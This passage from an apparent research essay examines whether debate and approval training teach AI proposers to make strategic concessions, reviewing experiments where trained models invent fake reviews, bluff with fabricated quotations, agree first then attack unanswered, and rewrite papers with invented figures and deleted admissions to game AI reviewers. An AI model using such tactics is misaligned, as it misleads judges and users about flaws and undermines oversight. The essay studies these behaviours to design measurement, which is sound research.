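An imitation review is close to the opposite of an admission, because the judge reads that someone has already looked for weaknesses and found none. In the hospital plan, the equivalent would be a false statement that an independent reviewer had examined the rollback and had no concerns. That goes beyond favorable framing because it invents a fact, much like the invented policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

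The prompts may have encouraged this trick. Alice's instructions warned her about an opponent named Bob, and the judge's instructions in single-player training said that Bob was absent but would win if Alice was wrong. This left Bob's role open for Alice to play. She might have learned something else in a single-player setup that never mentioned an opponent.

With a real Bob in the game, Alice's late solutions didn't show the same tricks, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem. This is plausibly because she gains little by inventing a Bob who finds no flaws when the real Bob speaks next and lists some. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand which tricks debate prevents, or why.

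They also found that a model's success with the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its success at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's mistakes may be similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A proposer that learned to win approval by not mentioning a certain kind of flaw might therefore do the same with plans it had never seen, but nobody has tested this.

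### What Alice admitted

Kenton and colleagues published five complete transcripts. Alice never admits a weakness in her answer in them, though she comes close in two. The researchers chose the transcripts to illustrate other points, so we can't tell from them how rare admissions were.

One problem was to find when three logarithms form a geometric sequence. Alice used an equation and acknowledged that it holds only if the first term isn't zero. She then checked the zero case separately and correctly ruled it out. Bob claimed that this separate treatment contradicted her own logic. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected his attack, so the caveat did Alice no harm that time. But it gave Bob something to quote, and with a less careful judge she might have scored better by leaving it out.

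In another transcript, the prompt told Alice to give a wrong answer. Early in training, she tried one approach on five cases, wrote that none of them worked, and then gave 1024 as her answer anyway. The text contained everything the judge needed, but the judge had to connect the failed cases to the answer itself. Under the same kind of prompt, she sometimes revealed the instruction, writing that she "was supposed to give a wrong answer." Such slips disappeared later in training, mainly because she ignored the prompt and solved the problems correctly.

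The only rebuttal in the transcripts is purely defensive. Bob had merely asked the judge to look carefully at one derivative, and Alice replied that his critique was baseless. She had been prompted to argue against Bob as hard as she could, so the reply is weak evidence of what she learned in training.

### A critic that stopped conceding

Bob became much less candid about Alice's work because his reward favored disputing even her correct answers. If he confirms that Alice is right and all eight of the judge's votes go to her, he gets 0. If he quibbles and changes one vote, he gets 0.125. Alice was right about three times in four at her peak, so confirming every correct answer would have meant giving up his reward on most problems.

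The critic developed two main habits. He pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped or hadn't justified, and the judge found these criticisms convincing. He also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether numbers had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles occasionally earned him a fraction of the reward but rarely won a majority of the votes.

In a separate run, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do it reasonably well. So Bob probably wasn't just bad at recognizing correct answers, and the underlying model could have told the judge the truth more often than the trained Bob did.

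The instruction to be an "honest broker" had no lasting effect on when Bob conceded, but he kept using some of its language. The prompt asks him to find "the single, outcome-changing error" in a wrong solution, and he used that phrase for a nonexistent error when he attacked Alice's correct solution to the logarithm problem. A developer who searched his critiques for signs of honesty could easily have found the phrase reassuring.

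Bob behaved worse with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems by itself. Bob then relied mostly on bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solutions and falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and the judge often believed him.

When Alice could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and her accuracy rose nearly to the level she reached with the stronger judge and no reply. But her replies became aggressive too, with capital letters and accusations against Bob. Developers would discard those replies at deployment, but the same model also writes the first response, which users see.

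A proposer has less reason to disclose real flaws if the critic can succeed by bluffing. Disclosing the rollback problem protects the proposer when it takes away the critic's best argument, but it protects the proposer much less if the critic can do just as well by inventing a problem.

### Why Bob had a word limit

In early experiments without a length limit, Bob, the critic, exploited the judge's preference for long critiques and won on almost every problem. According to Kenton and colleagues, the accuracy of Alice, the proposer, then collapsed. When Alice loses whatever she writes, she gets almost no signal about which answers are better.

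They solved this by limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and Bob lost reward in proportion to any excess. The limit didn't apply to his private reasoning or to Alice's solutions. Accuracy was similar across the three limits, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Even with the limits, he used bold type and capitals and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

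Kenton and colleagues think debate training teaches players to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players. But a limit on the length of critiques may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

For a plan like the hospital's, a critic needs only a sentence to say that the project will finish late or that training will be expensive, but may need several steps of technical explanation to show that the rollback can fail. A word limit could therefore lower the detectability of the most serious flaw more than that of the others, which would give the proposer more reason not to mention it. Bob's prompt works against this by telling him to pick one decisive error and ignore minor issues.

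Bob also stopped improving early. Kenton and colleagues tested this by pairing each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and the reverse. Bob improved for roughly the first 25% of training and Alice for roughly the first 40%, but neither improved consistently after that. If a proposer admits only what its critic is likely to find, a critic that stops improving limits how much the proposer will have to admit.

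### Agreeing first and attacking last

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment in which the critic fooled the judge more and more as training went on. In that experiment, both players were versions of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the judge in the main runs was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The players debated competition problems from the MATH benchmark in either two turns (proposal and critique) or four (proposal, critique, rebuttal and a final word from the critic).

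The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the small judge, its final accuracy after debate training was between the results of training with a judge alone and training with known answers. But in the four-turn version, the critic learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. The judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals.

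The critic had also learned to wait until the proposer had used its only reply before objecting. It wrote in its first critique that "the proposal appears correct," then declared the proposal incorrect in its last turn.

This is the clearest example so far of a concession that training selected for its effect on the verdict. One plausible reason it worked is that the proposer had nothing to rebut after the first critique, so the real attack went unanswered. Another is that the early agreement made the critic look fair, so its change of mind seemed reluctant and therefore credible. Having the players submit their final statements at the same time would help separate the two explanations, because the critic would lose the advantage of going unanswered but could still look fair.

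Training could have selected this tactic without the critic planning any deception. The final turn shows the judge that the critic's earlier agreement was worthless, but this judge apparently didn't penalize the critic for the reversal.

The result is limited because it comes from one random seed, a small judge and a format that gave the critic the last word. The same tendencies appeared more slowly with a stronger judge. The critic also had at most 768 tokens for its private reasoning and 768 for each turn, which left little room for careful criticism.

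The problems were probably also too easy. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could solve most of them before training. A critic that sees mostly correct answers has few real errors to find, so it gets most of its reward from false attacks.

It is also a concession by a critic about someone else's work. A proposer that admits a flaw in its own plan can't simply take the admission back, because the judge may check. No one has reported a proposer that concedes a small flaw at the start to seem fair and then uses its rebuttal to deny a large one, which would be a closer equivalent.

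The order of turns could also affect the proposer, though less noticeably. If the proposer always gets a rebuttal, it can leave the rollback out of the plan and explain the problem only if the critic raises it. A user who sees only the first response would then never learn about the problem. In the four-turn experiment, a developer who kept only the critic's first turn, perhaps to review work, would have had a reviewer that approved bad work.

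Despite this, proposals kept improving. The algorithm compared several attempts at the same problem, so a correct proposal earned credit if the judge rejected it somewhat less often than a wrong one. Even an unfair critic can improve proposals if its attacks work better on bad ones, as proponents of debate training assume.

### Letting the critic agree

The critic could be allowed to agree honestly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a format in which the critic decides whether the proposer's answer is right, argues for that view and can't change sides. Both players can win. This format would rule out the agree-then-attack tactic, but they didn't train any of their models, so it's unclear what tactics would replace it.

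One study compared debate with a format that had no critic, using five pairings of stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. The critic helped in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judge approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

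In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judges checked much less when a critic was present, summarizing its opinion as if it were evidence. With such a judge, a critic that misses the rollback problem could do harm by agreeing with the plan, because its agreement would make an incomplete list of weaknesses look complete.

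The transcripts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed show how judges treat critics. They didn't count what proposers admitted.

### Whether the critic has to learn too

Kenton and colleagues report that early debate experiments with a fixed critic performed no better than single-player training and sometimes performed worse. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result in 2026 by selecting outputs instead of training a model.

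The group had a model write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged the results. Picking the solutions that the judge rated highest imitates training pressure on the proposer, and picking the critiques that lowered a solution's rating the most imitates pressure on the critic. Either pressure can be increased without the other.

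On the programming problems, using only the judge to pick solutions raised approval and lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Picking the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones added almost nothing on programming problems, logic puzzles or formal proofs. Rebuttals improved accuracy on programming and logic but lowered it on proofs.

These findings may be compatible. Selection from 50 solutions can exploit a critic's weakness only if one of those solutions happens to trigger it. Over many training steps, a model can learn what a fixed critic always misses and exploit it on every problem. A fixed critic might therefore look adequate in a selection experiment and then fail in training. That would be a particular problem for admissions of flaws, since the proposer could learn which flaws it can safely leave out. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 problems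 in its main analysis and says the experiment couldn't detect small benefits from a better critic.

The prompts in this study told the critic, and the proposer in its rebuttal, that they were "forbidden from conceding." That ruled out honest admissions by design, but it produced an example of favorable framing. A proposer had guessed a formula for the average length of a random walk from a single example. The critic tried the formula on several small cases, and it kept giving the right answer. The critic reported these results even though they went against it, but it described each one as a fluke, writing that the formula was "accidentally correct" and then that it matched "accidentally again."

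The judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right after reading that critique. The chance dropped to zero with another critique, which claimed a counterexample to the formula. In that case, a walk starts at the middle of three points in a line and must visit both ends. The formula gives an average of 6 steps, and the critic calculated 4. The correct average is 5, so the formula does fail, but the judge was convinced by a calculation that was also wrong.

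A proposer could use the same device by writing, "The rollback failed in one test, probably because of an unusual configuration." This discloses the failure and gives the judge a reason to ignore it. Unlike "as in any migration," such an explanation adds a new claim, which a critic could at least challenge.

### Earlier debate training and a negative result

Debate training had shown some benefits earlier. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. One debater was assigned to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers sampled pairs of speeches for the same side and trained the model to favor the one expected to leave the judge more confident in that side.

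Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and they quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. A model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent quoted 70% less than before training, although that estimate is very uncertain, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. The judge became no more accurate when reading its speeches.

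The debaters' success carried over to a judge they hadn't trained with, much more than the lone persuader's did. This suggests training against an opponent teaches a model to bring evidence instead of exploiting one judge's habits. If this held for plans, a proposer trained against a critic would support its claims better.

A model trained to debate wouldn't necessarily volunteer evidence against itself, since a debater defending a wrong answer would probably lose by admitting it was wrong. In the debates Arnesen and colleagues studied, each debater quoted passages that helped its own side, and the judge got a fuller picture by hearing both. Direct replies seemed to matter little. The judge was right 77% of the time in real debates and 75% of the time when it read speeches from both sides by models that never saw each other's arguments. One-turn debates, which had no replies, were also just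 as good as two-turn ones.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tests a more elaborate game that theorists designed to stop a dishonest player from hiding a flaw. A "prover" breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an "estimator" gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until a trusted model can check what is left. For the hospital plan, the estimator would have to give a probability for "the rollback will work." But the prover writes the list of smaller claims, so it could avoid this by leaving that claim out, unless the estimator noticed that the list was incomplete.

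The paper's abstract reports that the agents settled into degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or convey no information. The results don't really support this description, because the prover hardly changed. It was a one-billion-parameter model that was updated only once every five rounds, or at most 20 times in the main run. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator rated everything close to 50%.

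Larger models, with three and eight billion parameters, did no better. The experiment shows that small models are hard to train on this game with noisy rewards, but it shows little about which tactics a capable prover would learn. The prover's reward also came from the trusted model's checks rather than from anyone's approval.

### Why these proposers had little to admit

A brief search found no experiment that trains a proposer against a critic and records what the proposer admits about its own work. The existing experiments can't easily show what proposers admit, because in nearly all of them the judge decides whether a final answer is right.

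Under the rule from the hospital example, admitting a flaw benefits the proposer when k, the share of the penalty that remains after an admission, is smaller than q, the critic's chance of exposing the flaw. If Alice admits that her final answer is wrong, she loses as completely as if Bob had proved it, so k is 1. Since q can't be higher than 1, admitting the error can't benefit her, however good the critic is. She can benefit only by fixing the flaws she knows about. An experiment like this can therefore show that a critic improves proposals, but not whether a critic would make a proposer candid about the flaws that remain.

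Gaps in Alice's reasoning are a partial exception. The judge was told to ignore them if the final answer was correct, but Bob could still win votes by pointing out steps she had skipped. Alice could fill a gap, hide it or admit that she hadn't proved the step. Filling it was the best choice when she could, and Kenton and colleagues didn't report how often she hid gaps or how often she admitted them.

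Plans are different because a plan with an admitted flaw can still be the best one available. Kenton and colleagues want to extend debate training to tasks without a checkable answer. They suggest training with a weaker judge and evaluating the results with a stronger AI judge, kept out of training, in place of known correct answers. In such an experiment, a proposer could gain or lose by describing its plan's weaknesses. But the plan's measured quality would then depend on how the stronger judge reacts to the admission.

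## Whether evaluators reward an admission of weakness

Approval training can teach a proposer to make strategic concessions about its plans only if some admissions of weakness benefit the proposer. An admission can do so by earning more approval than silence, or by lowering approval less than the same flaw would if a critic exposed it.

Psychologists, using human judges, have mostly compared admitting a weakness with having someone else expose it. Studies of AI judges have mostly compared different wordings of the same text, with no critic to expose a weakness, so they differ from the human studies in more than the kind of judge.

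### Telling jurors the bad news first

Trial lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when a party reveals damaging facts about itself before its opponent can. Williams and colleagues tested the tactic in two mock trials. In the larger study, 1,257 psychology students read or heard one of three versions of a criminal assault trial. In one version, nobody mentioned damaging evidence about the defendant. In another, the prosecutor raised it. In the third, the defense attorney raised it and the prosecutor then repeated it. In the other study, 148 students listened to a civil negligence trial in which the damaging evidence concerned the plaintiff's key witness. Either nobody mentioned it, the opposing attorney did, or the witness raised it himself.

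In both trials, the evidence did significantly less damage when the side it hurt had raised it first, even though those jurors in the criminal trial heard it twice. Williams and colleagues' analysis suggested that volunteering the evidence made the side that raised it more credible, which in turn affected the verdicts.

This result is the reason the hospital example assumes that k, the share of the penalty that remains after an admission, is below 1. When k is below 1, admitting a flaw helps a proposer who expects the critic to find it, but it may not be better than staying quiet when the critic might miss it. Kotowski (2004) reviewed the research in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information* and described a common pattern in which speakers are most persuasive when nobody reveals the damaging information, less persuasive when they reveal it themselves, and least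 persuasive when someone else does.

Kotowski also describes two unpublished studies in which admissions did unusually well. In one, a person who had recently caught a curable sexually transmitted disease asked someone for a date. The proportion who agreed was 60% when the disease never came up, 50% when somebody else revealed it, and 70% when the person volunteered it. Exposure lowered the acceptance rate by 10 percentage points and admission raised it by 10, so k was −1. A proposer facing such a judge would confess even without a critic. In the other study, voters were almost as willing to support a candidate who admitted taking part in a scandal as they were when there was no scandal, which puts k near zero.

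It's hard to say why the results differ so much. The effect looked largest in dating and smallest in court, but Kotowski points out that the studies also measured different things. The dating study counted acceptances, the political study asked how persuasive the candidate was, and the trial study asked for verdicts. He ran his own experiment with the same measures in legal, interpersonal and relational settings, but the results didn't match his hypotheses.

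### Trusting the speaker or excusing the flaw

Researchers also disagree about why stealing thunder works. A 2003 study by Dolnik, Case and Williams, which Kotowski discusses, found that credibility didn't explain the effect after all. Kotowski thinks neither this study nor the original one measured credibility well enough to settle the matter, partly because trustworthiness and expertise may affect persuasion differently. Another explanation he considers is that people who think well of a speaker for volunteering something come to see what was volunteered as less bad.

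If an admission makes the judge trust the proposer, conceding the delay and the training costs makes the whole hospital plan more believable, including the parts that omit the rollback problem. If an admission only makes the admitted flaw look milder, the proposer has some reason to admit the rollback problem too. The judge then learns about the lost records but takes them less seriously than it should.

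Kotowski borrows an example of the first effect from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who watched a waiter earn better tips than his colleagues. When a customer ordered a dish that wasn't particularly good, the waiter said so and recommended one that cost slightly less, seemingly giving up part of his own tip. According to Cialdini, customers concluded that he knew the food and was on their side, and they ordered more and tipped him more. The waiter's advice may have been sound, but if he gave it because it increased his tips, it was also a strategic concession that cost him little.

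### Careful jurors, explained confessions and answered objections

A good opinion of the speaker should matter less to a judge who examines the evidence. *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts* compared mock jurors who were encouraged to think carefully with others who could process the case only superficially. Stealing thunder made guilty verdicts less likely only in the second group. These jurors seemed to use the speaker's credibility as a shortcut for deciding whether to accept the arguments.

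A confession can also become more effective without revealing more about the fault. In the main experiment of *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024), 201 Canadian students read about a politician whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some learned this from an oversight committee and others from the politician himself. In some versions, he also explained why he was going public (he didn't want to break the public's trust) or how he had discovered the problem (through an "extensive investigation").

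Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues pooled this experiment with five others, some of them about doctors. Both kinds of explanation made the person confessing seem more trustworthy and credible, but not more expert. Neither added substantive facts about the wrongdoing.

In one check, students credited the politician with moral reflection even when he hadn't mentioned any. They rated, from 1 to 9, how carefully he had thought about the morality of the case. The average was 4.93 after a plain confession, 6.28 when he gave his moral reasons, and 6.46 when he described only the investigation.

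A proposer could borrow both devices:

> We conducted an extensive review of this plan and believe the hospital deserves full transparency. Staff training will cost more than planned.

This admits only flaw C, the least serious of the three. The first sentence is favorable framing if the review took place. Otherwise, the proposer has invented a fact, much as Alice did when she wrote her own reviews in single-player training.

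Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the real reason for a confession can be unflattering, for example if an employee had threatened to reveal the fault. Similarly, a proposer trained against a critic may confess only what the critic would soon expose. A judge who kept this in mind would have less reason to be impressed by the confession.

In a meta-analysis of two-sided messages, which mention arguments against their own position, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that mentioning objections helps only when the message also refutes them. "The move will finish two weeks late, but the old system will keep running until then" should therefore do better than mentioning the delay alone.

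Answering an objection is legitimate, and the hospital would want to know that the old system will keep running. The problem arises when a flaw has no good answer. If the plan has no second backup, the proposer can admit the rollback problem without answering it, leave it out, or offer a weak answer such as "as in any migration." Judges who can't tell a weak answer from a good one will reward the weak one.

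### What AI judges seem to prefer

Ye and colleagues found in December 2024 that AI reviewers echo the limitations a paper discloses. Their figure measures how closely a review's criticisms match those limitations. It doesn't show that reviewers reward the admissions, because a reviewer can repeat a limitation with or without lowering the score for it. The result is better evidence that authors can influence what an AI reviewer writes about. It is also two years old, and the models have changed a great deal since.

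*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a first idea, from a much larger dataset, of whether admissions go along with approval. In the study, 21 AI judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, choosing which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, including "acknowledgment of limitations." The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the comparison counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times. The study then measured how often the answer with more of a quality was also the one that the original dataset had labeled as better.

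| Quality | How often the answer with more of it was the preferred one |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 78.8% |
| Calibration | 75.2% |
| Completeness | 71.3% |
| Confidence | 65.2% |
| Verbosity | 58.7% |
| Acknowledgment of limitations | 58.5% |
| Uncertainty expression | 55.7% |
| Hedging | 54.3% |

The percentages are medians across the judges, and picking an answer at random would give 50%. Admissions therefore coincided with approval slightly more often than not. But the labels came from people, other AI models or a benchmark's criteria, depending on the dataset, and not from the 21 judges.

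The figures are also correlations. An answer that acknowledges its limitations is probably longer and more thorough than one that doesn't, and verbosity has almost the same percentage. The admission itself might add nothing, or might even lower an answer's chances of being preferred while the rest of the answer makes up for it. The 58.5% also covers only the 27% of pairs for which judges gave a consistent comparison on this quality.

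Cao and colleagues separately estimated how much each quality counted in the judges' own choices. On a scale where the average quality has a weight of 1, acknowledgment of limitations had a weight of 1.04, while uncertainty expression and hedging each had about 0.56. These weights measure only how strongly each quality influenced the choices, so we can't tell from them whether the judges rewarded or penalized admissions.

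Their most useful result for this question may be that when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 92.9% of the time on which answer acknowledged more limitations, provided both had given a consistent comparison. However, the judges' estimated weights for the various qualities differed considerably. AI judges seem to identify the same admissions but may weight them differently, so a value of k measured with one judge may not hold for another.

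Developers can also change these weights. Cao and colleagues raised a judge's average agreement with the datasets' labels from 66.5% to 72.0% by recombining its comparisons with new weights, without retraining it. A developer could use the same method to make admissions count for more. But a judge that rewards the answer with more acknowledged limitations could score an answer that admits two trivial limitations above one that admits a single serious limitation.

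### Hedged answers in job interviews

In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wording with a controlled experiment, which gives better evidence of that effect than a correlation. They wrote two answers with the same content to each of 100 interview questions, one direct and one hedged with phrases such as "I think" and "it seems." Seven AI models scored simulated interviews of ten questions each and then decided whether the candidate should advance.

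Every model scored hedged answers lower than confident ones, with averages of 2.610 and 3.276 on a five-point rubric. According to the abstract, hedged answers scored 25.6% lower, but these averages give a difference of about 20%. The 25.6% figure is close to the percentage by which confident answers outscored hedged ones. Candidates who hedged also got worse hiring decisions.

The models' explanations suggest that hedging affected how they judged the content. Kharchenko and colleagues looked for complaints about a lack of detail and found them in 60 of 66 explanations for hedged interviews, compared with 53 of 66 for confident ones. They take these similar numbers as a sign that the two sets of answers were equally detailed. If so, the seven extra complaints about hedged interviews don't reflect a real difference in detail.

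These results seem to conflict with Cao and colleagues' figure for hedging, which was slightly above 50%. The interview study kept the content the same, whereas the hedged answers in Cao and colleagues' data may have been better in other ways. The setting also matters, as Kharchenko and colleagues note that people value hedging in scientific writing but often take it as a sign of uncertainty in a job interview.

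The experiment shows a penalty for sounding unsure, but it doesn't show one for admitting a flaw, because none of the hedged answers admitted one. The penalty could still distort a weaknesses section. The training costs are nearly certain, so the proposer can state flatly that "staff training will cost more than planned." The rollback problem is a risk, so an accurate description needs words such as "could" and "if." A judge that penalizes such words would be less likely to reward the most serious admission, even if it didn't penalize admissions themselves. This is an inference from the interview results, and a judge of technical plans might well be more tolerant of hedging.

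### Rewriting a paper for an AI reviewer

Scientific papers are closer to the hospital plan than interview answers are, because a reviewer has to weigh a paper's stated limitations against everything else in it. For *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 60 conference papers with AI reviews of them and asked for versions that would score higher. They used four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and rewriting a paper cost about 25 cents.

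The rewritten papers contained more hedging, which might suggest that AI reviewers like caution. On average, rewriting added 52.4 hedging words to a paper and removed 29.4, a net gain of 23 words in an entire paper. The reported increase of 78.2% means that rewriting added 78.2% more hedging words than it removed, not that the papers contained 78.2% more hedging.

The rewriting models also added a net of about 10 words of emphasis per paper, such as "strong" and "robust." Baumann and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately, so either could have helped, hurt or made no difference. The prompts also told the models to make sure claims were "appropriately scoped" or "appropriately qualified," which by itself could account for the extra hedging.

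Some of the changes went well beyond style. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least one point. One had gained a section of invented accuracy figures. Another had gained a section called "Answers to reviewer questions," which answered hypothetical concerns with generic explanations. The second addition resembles answering objections in advance, but the experiment can't show how much it contributed to the score.

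The instructions to the reviewing models may matter more here than the rewriting. The reviewers had to consider whether authors were honest about strengths and weaknesses, and their instructions included the line "authors should be rewarded for being upfront about limitations." One reviewing model, GPT-5.1, used the phrase "honest discussion of limitations and" in its reviews of 11.7% of the papers. A reviewer with these instructions may praise candor without being able to check whether the list of limitations is complete. That would fit Guo's finding that AI reviewers often praised papers for honest limitations without scoring them noticeably higher.

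### Keeping small admissions and deleting large ones

Yang and colleagues used a more systematic method. Their system rewrote a paper, collected new AI reviews, kept the changes if the reviews improved, and repeated this for up to eight rounds. It was supposed to leave the experiments, figures and numerical results alone. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 across three reviewing models, and about 75% of papers gained at least one point.

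The system could choose from more than 20 tactics, several of which dealt with admissions of weakness. It could add minor limitations to direct the reviewer's attention, or explain an omission as a deliberate decision. It could also delete direct admissions that the experiments were insufficient, and remove modest words such as "preliminary." Used together, these tactics would produce a strategic concession, disclosing small weaknesses while hiding large ones. But Yang and colleagues wrote the list, and the system only had to choose from it, so the study doesn't show that a model would discover this combination through training.

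The results don't isolate each tactic's contribution because the system used several at once. When it removed self-deprecating words, 40.0% of the versions became the new best, compared with 30.8% of versions overall. Versions that expanded the discussion of the results did slightly better, at 44.9%, and the reviewer's opinion of both their strengths and weaknesses improved more. The main results don't include a separate figure for adding minor limitations or deleting serious admissions.

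In one case study, an AI reviewer criticized a paper for testing a new measure without comparing it to similar ones based on information theory. The system added a paragraph explaining why one such comparison would be impractical. The reviewer then acknowledged the explanation and softened its complaint, although the comparison was still missing. The reviewer had also objected that the paper used only two datasets. After the system described them as "complementary data regimes," the reviewer repeated the phrase as praise but still mentioned the narrow scope.

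This was also the paper whose reviewer adopted planted limitations as its own criticisms. Two of the five weaknesses in the new review were these limitations, yet the score rose from 3 to 6. The system had also improved the presentation of the paper's strengths, so it's impossible to tell whether admitting the limitations helped.

Admitting weaknesses may do little harm when a text also promotes its strengths. In 15.8% of the rounds in which a paper's score rose, the reviewer became harsher about its weaknesses. A proposer could presumably admit more flaws and still raise its score by describing the benefits of its plan more impressively. The judge would then know more about the plan's flaws but still rate it too highly.

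The rewriting probably changed more than the presentation. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and rewritten papers without knowing which was which, and 20 pairs had kept the same scientific content by Yang and colleagues' standard. On a scale from 0 to 2, the experimental setups scored 1.93 for similarity, but the conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97. Yang and colleagues treat the conclusions as presentation, but a paper's main claims are part of its content, so at least some of the higher scores probably rewarded stronger claims and not just better framing.

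The reviewers' scores didn't depend entirely on wording. Papers with concrete gaps, such as tests on a single dataset, usually stopped improving at about 5.0 to 5.5, so serious weaknesses still counted, at least when the reviewer could see them in the paper. A rollback problem buried in technical detail might be harder to see.

### From jurors to AI judges

For the hospital plan, the findings on people and on AI judges both suggest that admitting the rollback problem is less rewarding than admitting the delay or the training costs. The proposer can state the delay and the training costs plainly and offer an answer, such as keeping the old system running or spreading the training over several months. The rollback problem, already the hardest for a critic to find, needs more cautious wording and has no good answer unless someone adds a second backup.

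Admitting a weakness could help less when the judge is careful. Stealing thunder stopped working on mock jurors who had the means to think the case through, and the same may be true of AI judges. Zhou's judge approved most wrong answers until it had to solve each problem itself, and Kenton and colleagues' judge often believed false accusations once they turned off its reasoning. Neither experiment involved an admission, but both suggest that an AI judge relies on other cues when it isn't checking the substance, and an author's apparent candor could be one of them.

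No AI study has yet repeated the central comparison from the mock trials. None of them had the author reveal a flaw in one version and a critic reveal the same flaw in another, so they can't be used to estimate k in debate training. Guo's experiment comes closest because it measured how much papers lost by stating their limitations, but it compared them with papers that left the limitations out, not with papers whose limitations a critic revealed.

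AI judges also differ from jurors in that developers write their instructions. Baumann and colleagues' reviewers were told to reward candor about limitations, but a developer could just as easily tell a judge to subtract points for every weakness. Whether admitting a weakness improves a score therefore depends partly on how developers design the judge.

Human studies are inconsistent on whether admitting a weakness helps, but a proposer could still learn to do it. A lawyer who admits a weakness before opposing counsel raises it gets one verdict from one jury and has to guess whether the tactic suits the case. A proposer in training submits thousands of plans to the same judge and gets a score for each, so it could learn which admissions that judge rewards, even if they wouldn't work on other judges.

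## How to measure the difference between candid disclosure and favorable framing

The experiment described here would give a proposer a plan whose flaws the researchers already know, then record which flaws the proposer admits. None of the experiments so far did this. Nobody has run the experiment described here, and all the results in its worked examples are invented.

Researchers would train copies of one model in three ways and give each copy plans with planted flaws. They would then compare the flaws each copy admits with those it can find when its answer has no consequences.

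### Three ways to train the same proposer

In each training task, the proposer receives a draft plan, some supporting documents and a fixed budget. It revises the plan, adds a "Weaknesses" section and submits both. The draft contains planted flaws, and the budget is too small to repair all of them. The three arms of the experiment differ in how the proposer earns its reward:

- **Approval only.** A judge reads the plan and the weaknesses section and votes several times. The reward is the share of votes to approve.
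- **Approval with a critic.** The judge also reads a critique by a second model, which trains alongside the proposer and earns reward when the judge rejects the plan.
- **Correctness.** A program checks the revised plan against the list of planted flaws. The reward is the share of their total severity that the proposer has removed, and nobody scores the weaknesses section.

The correctness arm shows what happens to admissions when they don't affect the reward. Plans don't usually have a right answer, but the list of planted flaws provides a partial one. The list can't cover new flaws that the proposer introduces while revising, so people should check a sample of the revised plans.

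The arms should otherwise be as similar as possible, with the same starting model, judge, prompts and learning rate. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the learning rate differed between arms.

After training, the proposers write weaknesses sections for new plans that they can't revise. If they could revise the plans, a proposer that had fixed the rollback and one that was hiding the problem could write the same paragraph. A second test allows revisions, and raters add up the severity of the remaining flaws. This test measures whether the plans improve, which is the benefit that supporters of debate training care about most. No critic takes part in either test, since users normally see only the proposer's first response.

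Independent experts should rate the severity of each flaw before training begins, without knowing how hard the flaw is to find. The ratings also need a common scale, on which one flaw rated 10 does as much harm as ten flaws rated 1. Existing labels may not have such a scale. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* calibrates severity within each type of error but not across types, so a "severe" citation error and a "severe" calculation error may do very different amounts of harm. Asking the experts to estimate each flaw's expected cost to the hospital would help.

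### Counting only the flaws a model can find

Silence about the rollback doesn't show whether the proposer hid the problem or missed it. Feng and colleagues had the same difficulty with failed puzzles. The proposed experiment therefore has each trained model review the same plans in a separate conversation, where it is told that the hospital has already decided and wants a list of problems for its records.

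Researchers count a flaw as known to the model if it appears in, say, at least four of five such reviews. If the model lists the rollback in those reviews but leaves it out of its weaknesses section, ignorance probably doesn't explain the omission. If the model doesn't mention the rollback in the reviews either, the omission isn't evidence about candor, so researchers leave that flaw out of the analysis.

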